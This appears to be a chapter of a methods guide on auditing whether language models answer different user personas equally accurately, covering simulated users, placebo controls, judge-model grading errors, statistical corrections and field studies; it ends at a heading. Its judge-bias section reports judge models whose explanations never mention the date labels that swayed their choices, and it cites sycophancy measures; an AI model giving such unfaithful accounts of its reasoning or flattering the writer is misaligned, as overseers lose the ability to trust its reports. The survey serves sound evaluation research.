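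The underlying difficulty is that language models fill in whatever a prompt leaves out. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in experiments where a model plays the user. In the paper's example, the same simulated 30-year-old man talks to two health coaches. The model may start to play a serious athlete when one coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and someone less active with the other coach. If the simulated man is more satisfied with the second coach, the reason could be the coach or the change in the kind of person the model is playing.

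Their proposed check is to ask the simulated user, in each condition, about a trait that the experiment should not be able to change, such as race. They then measure the distance between the two distributions of answers, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's shares. If the distributions differ, the two conditions no longer simulate the same kind of person. Like the measures of spread discussed earlier, the distance is above zero by chance in any finite sample.

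A persona audit can use this check. After presenting each persona, the auditor asks the model in a separate conversation to guess traits that the two personas are meant to share. If the model guesses a low income for the Iranian user 70% of the time and for the American user 50% of the time, the distance is 20 points, and income may explain part of an accuracy gap between them. The auditor can then state the same income for both and repeat the test. Lin and colleagues found that specifying attributes closely tied to the setting can substantially reduce this kind of bias, while specifying less relevant ones helped inconsistently and sometimes made the bias worse.

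Whether a model's assumptions about a user's income confound an audit depends on what the audit is meant to show. If the auditor wants to know whether people with Iranian names get fewer right answers, those assumptions are part of how the harm occurs. They are a confound only if the auditor claims that the model reacts to nationality itself.

### Placebo profiles

A placebo profile is as long as the persona but describes no relevant trait, like the passage about Washington, DC, in Kelley and Riedl's debate experiment. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly with no profile, 88% with a placebo and 85% with the persona. The extra text accounts for 2 points of the 5-point drop, and something in the persona accounts for the other 3.

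Several other recent experiments use such controls, although none measures accuracy across users. *The Quine Test* (2026), a study of how well a written self-description captures a model's behavior, used 529 words about ocean currents as a placebo. It also reran the baseline prompt to separate the effect of unrelated text from randomness. In another control, it moved the description from the system prompt to the user's message. This control would be sensible in persona audits too, because products insert user information in different places.

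Matching a control prompt to a persona prompt in length is easier than choosing control content that doesn't affect the results. In *PsyAgent* (2026), which gives models psychological profiles, the control prompt averaged 513.9 tokens and the profile prompt 514.3. The control kept the profile layout but took its content from a mismatched profile, which the paper warns may have added contradictory cues. Neutral content can also have effects. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) used a generic profile of skills, interests and career goals as a length-matched control in simulated economic games. In one family of games, the model's choices were closer to people's with this control than with no profile.

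A persona audit should use several placebo passages on different subjects. A passage about ocean currents is a poor placebo for a science exam because it might prime the model for scientific questions. If the auditor directly compares two personas of the same length and layout, the effect of the extra text should largely cancel out, so a placebo matters less.

Another option is to vary how much of the text comes from the persona while keeping the total length the same. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 13 combinations of profile and earlier conversation. In some, they interleaved a conversation in the user's character with technical discussion, so that about half or about a tenth of the text came from the persona. An effect that grows with the persona's share is hard to attribute to length.

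### Caricatures and pupils who know too much

A language model may exaggerate when it writes the biographies. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed an early way to measure this in *CoMPosT*. They call a simulation a caricature if it is recognizable as the group and emphasizes the group's supposed characteristics at the expense of the topic. They had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers as 15 kinds of people, with 100 responses per combination of persona and topic. They first used a classifier to test whether the responses differed from those of an unspecified "person". They then scored whether the wording was closer to the topic or to what GPT-4 wrote for that persona when given no topic.

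All 15 personas were distinguishable from the default. On the forum, exaggeration was greatest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas, and for broad, uncontroversial topics such as health. When asked for a nonbinary person's comment on computers and electronics, GPT-4 wrote mainly about identity. The method compares the model's outputs only with each other, so it can't show how far the comments are from what real people write. It also misses some stereotypes, such as a simulated woman's delight with her new vacuum cleaner, and the simulated women scored low on caricature.

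A caricatured persona gives the model a stronger cue about the user than most real users would, so a difference in accuracy between such personas may be larger than in ordinary use.

Simulated users can also be too capable. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6, who gave nearly 72,000 answers to 750 reading questions. The models were told to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old and that the pupil might make mistakes.

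| Who answered | Average correct (%) | Distance from real pupils' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Real pupils | 68.7 | – |
| A second group of real pupils | 66.1 | 0.006 |
| Random guessing | 37.8 | 0.518 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.8 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4 | 0.732 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.5 | 0.773 |

The last column compares the whole distribution of scores with that of the real pupils, and zero means the two are identical. Random guessing came closer to the real pupils than any model did, because its scores varied. Within both the GPT and the Gemini families, the more capable model simulated pupils less realistically. Telling the model to act like a child did not narrow the gap, but limiting how many facts from the text it could hold in memory did.

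As described above, Claude 3 Opus lost accuracy when it slipped into the villager's role, but the models in this study took on a child's role and still got nearly everything right. Leakage may therefore cause wrong answers, but an auditor who finds it can't assume that it explains the accuracy gap.

### Right about groups, wrong about people

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built personas from members of a Dutch panel and compared the personas' answers with those the same people later gave. In the larger set of questions, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of a person's answers with no information about them. Adding 34 background variables, such as age, household and income, raised this only to 50.7%, and adding a summary and relevant examples of earlier answers raised it to 53.1%. The background variables did bring the overall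 distribution of answers much closer to the real one, so demographic details seem to help a model predict the answers of groups more than those of individuals.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, found a similar split when 37 models answered questionnaires as Lithuanian employees. The 263 real respondents used more of the answer scale, and a simple classifier could tell nearly every model's answers from theirs. But changing only the job role in a profile moved the models' answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the 0.46 difference between real managers and other staff. Changing only education moved them by 0.33, compared with a difference of 0.44 among real respondents. Simulated answers can therefore be distinguishable from real ones and still differ between groups by roughly the right amount. The human sample was small, so the comparison is rough.

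### Simulated users in conversation

Simulating a user in a conversation is harder, because the simulated user has to react to what the assistant writes. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used 1,777 real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed the user's stated position. A model wrote the user's next message, and another model judged whether the real and simulated messages pushed back.

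Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, a version of GPT-6, did so after 27.1% of both. Labeling explains part of the difference, since the simulator often restated its request instead of objecting openly, but Huang estimates that a gap remains when such replies count as pushback where appropriate. The simulator's pushback depended far more on whether the assistant was right than on whether it challenged or endorsed the user. When the assistant endorsed the simulated user's own position, the simulator still objected to 16% of positions judged correct and 58% of those judged incorrect. Real users objected to 7% and 12%.

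A simulator like this can inflate an assistant's accuracy. Suppose an assistant answers 80% of questions correctly at first, and when the user objects, it corrects half of its wrong answers and abandons a tenth of its right ones. Its final accuracy is 84.5% with the simulator's rates of objection and 80.6% with the real users' rates, so most of the improvement seen with the simulator comes from the simulator's own knowledge.

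A challenge affected a second GPT model and two Claude models about as much as it affected real users, or at least came closer to doing so, although all three pushed back too often overall. In contrast, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks and found that the simulators were more cooperative than people and pushed back less when something went wrong. Both results may hold, because the two studies used different tasks and Huang selected conversations with unusually clear challenges. An auditor can't apply one general correction if the direction of the error depends on the task and the model.

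Simulated users also match some groups of people better than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete online shopping tasks with a GPT-4o assistant, and compared the results with a simulated user's. Success rates differed by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American English. Replacing only the model that played the user could also change the assistant's success rate by as much as 9 points, from 67% to 76%.

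Part of the average difference between real and simulated users is an artifact, because the researchers sorted tasks by difficulty using five simulated runs and then compared people with those same runs. Failing a task in all five runs probably reflected bad luck as well as difficulty, so a second set of simulated runs would also have done better on those tasks. This artifact affects both groups of speakers and doesn't explain the difference between them. The simulated user had no assigned dialect, so the study shows that a generic simulated user represents some people poorly, but it doesn't test whether a simulated speaker of African American English would do better.

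Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *AgentPersonaBench*. Their 2,460 tasks test whether a trait in a long profile affects what a model does when the task doesn't mention that trait. For example, a model given a vegan's profile must order a meal without choosing animal products. The best of 20 model configurations passed 84.7% of the tasks. Only 38% to 64% of traits held across survey, chat, website and desktop versions of the same scenario. The benchmark measures whether a profile governs behavior, which a simulated user needs, but a simulated vegan that never makes an exception may pass every task and still not resemble most real vegans.

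### When a simulation counts as evidence

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains when simulated people can support conclusions about real ones. Researchers often show that a model reproduces some human results, then trust it in related settings. Hullman and colleagues accept this for exploration, such as choosing which study to run next, but not for confirming a hypothesis. In a comparison they cite of 156 published studies, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

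Their central objection is that a simulation can be accurate on average and still distort a comparison. Suppose a model predicts how much people donate, slightly too high for one party's supporters and slightly too low for the other's. The errors cancel in the overall average, but the difference between the parties is wrong. In one demonstration they cite, labels that were 90% accurate biased an estimate by about 30%, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. An accuracy gap between personas is also a comparison, so any error that depends on the persona becomes part of the gap, while errors shared by both personas cancel out.

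For confirmation, they recommend calibrating the simulation against a sample of real people. Suppose simulated users show a gap of 4 points on 10,000 questions. On 500 of these questions, which real users from both groups also ask, the simulated gap is 5 points and the real one is 2. The simulation overstates the gap by 3 points there, so the corrected estimate is 4 − 3, or 1 point. The small sample limits the correction's precision. If the real and simulated differences disagree on a fifth of the 500 questions, the correction's standard error is about 2 points, and the corrected gap could be anywhere from about −3 to +5. The gain has also been modest in published applications. Adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones helped no more than adding 1,275 human decisions would have.

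An auditor can reply that a persona doesn't have to reproduce a person, because the auditor is studying the model, whereas social scientists simulate people to learn about them. The persona only has to trigger whatever the model infers about a certain kind of user, and the auditor then observes the model's answer directly.

This reply is largely right for single-question tests, because the simulated user does nothing after asking and the test has no further human behavior to imitate. If a paragraph about a village lowers accuracy, it does so even if no villager would write that paragraph. The reply is strongest for assistants with memory, where the product inserts the same kind of text, such as "the user is a retired nurse." Testers still need to check for leakage and confounds, because the persona has to trigger the intended inference and not some other one.

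Simulated personas provide stronger evidence when a test finds a gap in correctness than when it finds none. A gap found with a caricatured persona shows that the model can treat users unequally, though not how often it does. If no gap appears, the persona may have been too weak to trigger one. Real users reveal who they are over many messages and ask their own questions, so field evaluations are still necessary.

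In multi-turn tests, the final answer depends on what the user writes along the way, so the simulated user's behavior is part of what the audit measures. If the simulated professor objects to wrong answers more often than the simulated villager, the professor will end up with more right answers, even if the assistant treats them identically. In *PersonaChatBench*, the simulated professional's programs failed more often, but that result applies to real professionals only if they make similar requests.

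An auditor can avoid the problem by using the same prewritten follow-up messages for every persona, or by placing real conversations before a fixed question, as Kearney and colleagues did. Both methods restore the conditions under which the reply holds, but neither can measure how users' reactions affect the answers they get. To include those reactions, the auditor needs real people from each group, at least enough to calibrate the simulator separately for each persona.

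## How errors by judge models create or hide accuracy gaps

A measured accuracy gap is a difference between two sets of grades, so it can come from the grader as well as from the model. When answers are free text, auditors often use a judge model, a second language model that grades each answer as right or wrong. If its grades depend on an answer's length, tone or reading level, they can show a gap between two equally accurate sets of answers or hide a real one.

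### When a program can grade the answers

Auditors don't need a judge when answers have a fixed form. A program can compare a multiple-choice letter with the key or run code against tests. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng and colleagues ran the finished programs, but for financial advice they had to apply a rubric. They scored how well answers fit the user's preferences separately from the task, so a friendly explanation could not make up for a wrong solution.

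Exact matching is unreliable when a correct answer can take many forms. For one test question, about when jelly beans became associated with Easter, the reference answer is "during the 1930s". Human graders accepted a model's answer of "in the early 20th century", but exact matching would reject it.

Even with multiple choice, the program has to find the answer in the response, and it may fail more often for one persona. Suppose a model tells an engineer "C" and a schoolchild "A good way to see this is to draw it, so the answer is C." A program that takes the first standalone capital letter reads the second answer as A. The auditor should count unreadable and ambiguous responses for each persona and check them by hand. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) checked responses by hand when they contained extra text. They also tried taking the model's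 most probable option as its answer, which needs no extraction. With this method, the average standard deviation of the scores for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 2.0 to 1.3 points, although some of that drop may come from removing randomness in the generated text.

### How judge errors become accuracy gaps

Let p be the share of answers that are right, s the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The accuracy that the auditor observes is then

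p × s + (1 − p) × f.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula with the medical terms "sensitivity" for s and "specificity" for 1 − f.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time for both persona A and persona B, and the judge accepts 5% of wrong answers for each. If the judge accepts 97% of right answers for A, the observed accuracy is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 87.8%. If it accepts 93% of right answers for B, the observed accuracy is 84.2%. The judge's errors have created a gap of 3.6 percentage points. Here, a difference between personas in the acceptance rate for right answers changes the gap nine times as much as an equal difference in the rate for wrong answers, because there are nine times as many right answers.

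The same rates can hide a gap if they favor the persona for which the model is less accurate. If the judge accepts 93% of right answers for A and 97% for B, and the model is right 90% of the time for A but only 86.1% for B, the measured accuracy is 84.2% for both.

When the judge has the same error rates for both personas, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by s − f, where s is the share of right answers the judge accepts and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If s is 97% and f is 5%, a true gap of 5 points appears as 4.6 points. The quantity s − f, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

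Even a judge that treats both personas alike reduces the test's power, because its mistakes look like flips. Suppose the true gap is 1 point, 5% of answers truly flip, and the judge errs independently on the two answers to each question. If the judge accepts 97% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, the observed flip rate is about 10.4%, and 80% power takes about 9,700 questions instead of the 3,900 needed with an error-free judge. A rerun baseline graded by the same judge includes these random mistakes, but it can't remove a bias against one persona's style. Adding questions can't remove that bias either, and it makes the false gap more statistically significant.

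### What sways a judge

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines scoring bias as a systematic change in score when an answer's surface changes but its facts and logic stay the same. Models change the surface of their answers for different users. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), explanations tended to read at college level for prompts in standard American English, and more often at twelfth-grade level or below for prompts in African American English.

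The clearest evidence about right-or-wrong grading concerns hedging. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to 2,000 answers to factual questions without changing their content, and gave the judges a reference answer. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's right answers when unhedged but only 73.7% when hedged, and its acceptance of wrong answers fell from 17.9% to 11.4%. At those rates, hedging every answer would lower the observed accuracy of a model with a true accuracy of 90% from 85.2% to 67.5%. If the model hedged an extra fifth of its answers for one persona, the judge would create a gap of about 3.5 points.

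Human graders were about equally accurate on plain answers (87.3%) and hedged ones (87.0%), but the effect of hedging varied widely among judge models. When the same correct answers were hedged, the share accepted fell from 95.0% to 47.8% for Llama 3 8B and from 94.8% to 91.8% for Llama 3 70B, and rose slightly for GPT-4 Turbo. These models are old, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would grade hedged answers. An auditor can test a current judge by adding hedges to a few hundred answers and having it grade both versions.

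Evidence on length and dialect is less direct. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes judges' preference for longer answers and polite or emotional wording. That preference may be weaker when the judge can only choose between right and wrong. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models, which score responses during training, matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American Language than on White Mainstream English. A judge with the same weakness would be less reliable whenever a model answers in the user's dialect, as Claude 3 Opus sometimes did for Jimmy.

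Judges can also react to a stated identity. Sorokovikova and colleagues gave models 1,800 MMLU questions, each with an answer from a user described as male or female, and asked whether the answer was correct. Wherever the difference was significant, the model accepted the female user's answer more often, even when it was wrong. They didn't correct for testing several models, but chance alone would not produce differences so consistently in one direction. The models date from 2024, and the user wrote the answer, whereas in a persona audit the user only asks the question. The result is still a good reason to hide the user's profile from the judge.

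Reading a judge model's explanations is not a reliable way to detect bias in its choices. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked judge models to choose the better of two answers, then swapped invented labels about who wrote them or when. On factual questions, labeling an answer as new rather than old made GPT-4o 30 percentage points more likely to choose it, yet none of its explanations mentioned the date. Labels describing the author as educated or uneducated also affected the judges' choices, but this influence rarely appeared in their explanations.

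Self-preference, where a judge favors its own answers, should matter less in a persona audit than in a comparison of models, because the same model answers for every persona. It can still shrink a real gap. If a judge accepts 30% of its own wrong answers instead of 5%, a true gap of 5 points appears as 3.4.

How common self-preference is depends on the task and the measure. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found it in every judge that ranked medical answers. One judge, Terra, ranked its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors', even though it gave its own answers lower raw scores than other judges did. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), which had judges grade short answers as correct or incorrect, found little or none.

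Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suggest that many apparent cases of judges favoring their own answers have another cause. They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer. The judge often voted for the substitute about as readily as for its own answer, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance against this baseline. A judge that can't answer a question is often unsure how to grade it, whoever wrote the answer. In a persona audit, judge errors will therefore probably concentrate on the hardest questions, where a persona may also be most likely to change the answer.

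### Agreement with human graders

Studies usually validate a judge by comparing its judgments with people's on a sample of responses. For FABLE, the dataset of requests in more and less fluent English, Zhou and colleagues had two people rate the overall quality of 100 responses. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the average human score, but with so few responses, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.7. The two people agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71, which is on a different scale from the correlation).

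A correlation over a pooled sample can't show whether the judge is equally fair at every level of fluency. A judge that unfairly took a tenth of a point off every response to a less fluent user would hardly change the correlation, but it would produce an effect about as large as those Zhou and colleagues reported for one level of fluency. Comparing the judge's scores with human scores separately at low and high fluency would have tested this.

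The FABLE judge was given a standard translation of each request instead of the user's own wording, which sensibly keeps it from marking down a response for the user's English. But if the user's less fluent wording left out a requirement that the translation included, the judge would penalize the response for missing something the model never received. That penalty is appropriate for measuring whether users get what they wanted, but not for measuring whether the model treats them differently.

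### Giving the judge less to react to

An auditor can easily hide the persona from the judge by sending only the original question and the answer, without the biography, the memory entry or the user's spelling. This fails when the answer itself reveals the user, as in "A bar graph, Alexei". It is also unsuitable for questions whose right answer depends on the user. For those, the auditor can give the judge the answer key for that persona without describing the person.

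The auditor can also extract the claim before grading it. A program or another language model reduces "I'm not completely sure, but I think it's Canberra" to "Canberra", so the hedge cannot affect the grade. If the extracted claims for two personas are identical, the auditor can grade the claim once and use the result for both, so the judge cannot create a gap on that question.

Extracting the final answer from each response takes an extra model call and introduces its own errors. An extractor may pick "Sydney" from "Many people say Sydney, but it's Canberra", and a model may use that kind of sentence more often with beginners. Long answers are harder because the extractor may drop a qualification, such as "unless you take blood thinners", that medical advice needs to be correct. The auditor should therefore check a sample of extractions from each persona.

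A reference answer lets the judge compare two texts instead of relying on its own knowledge, which should help most on questions the judge can't answer itself. However, someone has to write and update the references, and one that is too narrow can lead the judge to reject acceptable answers. A reference also doesn't make the judge ignore style. GPT-4o had one in the hedging experiment and still rejected many more right answers when they were hedged.

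### Measuring the errors that remain

To find out whether the judge is equally accurate for both personas, people have to grade a random sample of the answers given to each, without knowing which persona received them. The auditor then calculates s and f for each persona.

Detecting the difference between acceptance rates of 97% and 93% with 80% power takes about 460 right answers per persona. If the model answers 90% of questions correctly, people have to grade about 510 answers per persona, or more than 1,000 for two personas. The estimate of f is much less precise, because only about 51 of those 510 answers are wrong. Human graders also make mistakes (they were 87% accurate in the hedging study), so difficult subjects may need experts or several graders per answer.

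### Correcting the estimate

The Rogan-Gladen correction solves the formula for p:

p = (observed accuracy − f) / (s − f).

In the earlier example, the corrected accuracy is (0.878 − 0.05) / 0.92 for persona A and (0.842 − 0.05) / 0.88 for persona B. Both equal 90%, so the correction removes the false gap.

The correction works only if the auditor estimates the judge's rates separately for each persona. An auditor who pools the labels would use an average s of 95% for both personas and get corrected accuracies of 92% for A and 88% for B. The false gap grows from 3.6 to 4.0 points because the pooled correction divides it by s − f without removing the bias.

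*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) includes a comparison in which the judge reversed the accuracy gap between two models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models increased that to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. One model's answers to two personas are probably more alike than two models' answers, but an auditor can't assume so. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each condition and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. The shared correction also failed on math questions where the interval for the difference included zero, so such an interval is not enough to justify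 shared rates.

Prediction-powered inference corrects the gap without estimating s and f. As in Hullman and colleagues' calibration of simulated users, the auditor takes the gap found with the judge's grades and subtracts the amount by which it exceeds the human graders' gap on the human-labeled questions. PPI++, a refinement, starts from the human graders' gap and adjusts it using the judge's grades, giving them less weight the noisier they are. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that ordinary prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be for right-or-wrong grades.

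The table shows these methods applied to the false gap of 3.6 points, assuming that 5% of answers truly flip, equally in both directions, and that the judge errs independently on the two answers to a question. The judge alone grades answers to 10,000 questions, and both the judge and people grade answers to another 500 under both personas.

| Method | Expected gap (points) | Standard error (points) |
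|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared rates | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate rates | 0 | 1.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0 | 1.4 |
| PPI++ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Human grades only | 0 | 1.0 |

The two methods with the smallest standard errors give the wrong answer. Of the methods that remove the bias, only PPI++ has a smaller standard error than human grades alone. Human grades are hard to improve on because a paired comparison has little variance when few answers flip, while this judge adds variance by being wrong about 3% of the time for A and 7% for B. If the judge were wrong on only 1% of answers for each persona, ordinary prediction-powered inference would have a standard error of about 0.7 points.

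Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the score of a single model. They compared seven judges with human votes on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two responses. No judge was accurate enough for the Rogan-Gladen correction to give a lower variance than the human votes alone. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough. By their formula, if a model's true accuracy is 90%, a judge has to grade at least about 93% of right answers and 93% of wrong answers correctly for the correction to be worthwhile.

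The methods also fail under different conditions. Prediction-powered inference needs the human-labeled questions to be a random sample of the whole audit. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the labeled sample has a different share of right answers from the audit, while the Rogan-Gladen correction does not. Only the Rogan-Gladen correction can therefore reuse labels from an easier or harder set of questions, and only if the judge's error rates are the same on both sets. No correction works with a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but estimated a lead of 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval excluded the true value.

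### Carrying the uncertainty into the interval

A confidence interval based only on the number of judge-graded questions ignores the judge's errors. In the table's example, it would run from about 2.9 to 4.3 points, although the true gap is zero. A corrected interval also has to include the uncertainty from the human-labeled sample. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with an s of 90% and an f of 30%, using 1,000 test answers and 200 labeled ones. The uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the judge's errors canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

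A bootstrap can combine the two sources of uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers had made similar points. On 164 human-labeled pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers resampled the reviewed papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for the two error rates from their likely range and applying the Rogan-Gladen correction. They used the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

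In a persona audit, the auditor would resample whole questions, keeping the answers for all personas together, and separately resample the labeled questions in the same way. This takes little computation, but the wider interval may leave the audit inconclusive. With PPI++ in the example above, the interval extends about 1.7 points on either side of the estimate, too wide to show equivalence within 1 point.

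### Choosing which answers people grade

Auditors can often measure the accuracy gap more precisely with the same human effort by having people grade only the pairs of answers that disagree, as in metamorphic testing. With 10,000 questions and a flip rate of 5%, people would grade about 500 flips, plus the pairs with two different wrong answers. The standard error would be about 0.2 points, compared with 0.8 for PPI++ with human grades for 500 randomly chosen questions.

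The judge's task then changes from deciding which answers are right to deciding whether two answers make the same claim. That is probably easier, and the judge doesn't need to know the right answer. But if it treats a right answer and a wrong one as equivalent, the audit misses the flip. People can grade a random sample of the pairs the judge called equivalent to estimate how often this happens. By the rule of three, if they find no flips among 300 such pairs, the hidden gap could still be as large as about 1 percentage point, so ruling out smaller gaps requires checking more pairs.

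## Studies with real users, and why a passed test may not hold for them

In the audits described so far, the auditor writes the persona, chooses the questions and usually sends them to the model through a developer API. Most people instead write their own questions and use a chatbot account with its own memory and settings. In a field evaluation, real users submit the questions through their own accounts. Several studies come closer to ordinary use than controlled tests do, but none of those below precisely measures the accuracy gap between two groups of real users.

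### Eight hundred people and 13 prompts

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, split equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted each of 13 prompts into a new chat, and copied the responses into a survey. The ChatGPT users first made sure the memory feature was on.

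For comparison, the researchers sent the same prompts through the API to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also simulated users in three ways. They put a randomly chosen real conversation before the prompt, put a real conversation on a related subject before it, or used a short profile.

Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations. When one asked for five companies the user might like, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API responses and Patagonia in 91%, compared with 35% and 37% of the responses in users' accounts. A good recommendation depends on who is asking, so this variation is not an error.

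Of the other four prompts, two were moral judgments and two were MMLU questions from college medicine. One MMLU question asked which DNA segment could result from a point mutation and a deletion, and the other compared blood pressure in the neck and the knee. Both MMLU questions have one right answer regardless of who asks, but responses from real accounts varied more than those from the API or any of the simulated users. On one question, real accounts produced all four answer options. Only the simulated users with profiles showed nearly as much variation, and they chose the right answer more often than the real accounts did.

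Two questions are too few to show how common this is. The researchers also chose them because their answers already varied when asked through the API, which avoided trivial cases but favored questions whose answers are easy to shift.

The cause is also uncertain, because each person asked each question only once and the data can't separate differences between users from randomness between runs. Some answers may also be copying errors. The researchers checked 50 of the chat links that participants had shared and found 32 usable. Of these, 27 contained a correct response to the intended question, four included earlier conversation despite the instructions, and one had the wrong content. If one response in 32 had the wrong content, about a dozen in 400 would, which is enough to add an answer option that the API never produced.

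The published comparison combines the four demographic groups, and splitting it by group would reveal little. With 100 people per group on each product and accuracy near 50%, a test on one question has 80% power only for gaps of about 20 points or more. The sample is also selective, because only 800 of the 1,606 people who started the survey finished it. Some of those who left didn't want to create or log in to a chatbot account, and others found the chatbot too slow.

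Wang, Ho and Koyejo ran a larger accuracy test with simulated users only. It used 514 MMLU questions and twenty simulated users, ten with conversation histories and ten with profiles. Scores varied more across these users than across ten ordinary API runs, and Gemini scored lower with every simulated user than in any API run. The researchers compare the range of scores with the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. But if reruns disagree on 10% of questions, ten identical runs would span about 3 points, so the API runs are a more informative comparison than the leaderboard.

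They also report that on 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer to a user with a history that it had not given in any of the ten API runs. This figure needs a second set of API runs as a baseline, because an answer with a 5% chance of appearing in each run has a 24% chance of being absent from the first ten runs and appearing at least once in the next ten, even if nothing about the user has changed.

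### The API and the chat interface

Part of the variation in real accounts may come from the product rather than the user. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested this without personalization. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the chat website and the closest matching API. They used new accounts with memory and chat history turned off, opened a new chat for every question, and asked each question five times.

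Scores averaged 3.4 points higher through the API, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems scored lower on the website, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. The table shows the averages for the nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | API (%) | Website (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 98.7 | 97.0 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 94.4 | 93.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 94.7 | 93.2 |
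| *TruthfulQA* (misconceptions) | 92.0 | 89.1 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 93.8 | 88.5 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 93.3 | 91.1 |
| *AA-Omniscience* (factual recall) | 49.9 | 46.0 |
| AITA (sycophancy) | 79.1 | 67.2 |

The benchmark in the last row uses pairs of posts about personal conflicts, where the second post reverses who is in the wrong. Its score is how often the model avoids siding with the writer both times, which is not accuracy in the usual sense. Without this benchmark, the average difference would be about 2.4 points. But it may be the most relevant of the nine for a persona audit, because it measures how far a model adapts its judgment to the person writing.

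The researchers couldn't fully explain the difference. Adding publicly circulated versions of the websites' hidden system prompts made the API answers about as inconsistent as the website answers, but did not close the accuracy gap. Changing the sampling settings had no significant effect on accuracy. The researchers also couldn't confirm that the websites and the API used the same version of each model, so version differences may explain some of the gap.

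If the website lowers accuracy by 3.4 points for every user, an audit through the API still measures the right gap between personas. But if it lowers accuracy by 2.4 points for one group and 4.4 for another, two groups with equal accuracy through the API will be 2 points apart on the website. Wang, Baumann and colleagues tested no personas, so their results don't show whether this happens. They did find that the website's effect is larger than the 1-point margin an auditor might use, so an auditor can't assume that it is the same for everyone.

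The audit also needs more questions on the website, where answers are less consistent. Two runs of the same question agreed on correctness 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% on the website. If the persona has no effect, those figures imply flip rates of 3.1% and 5.2%. Showing equivalence within 1 point with 80% power would take about 2,700 questions through the API and 4,500 on the website. Some of the variation among the 800 real users was probably due to this same inconsistency in the product.

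### Real messages with different names

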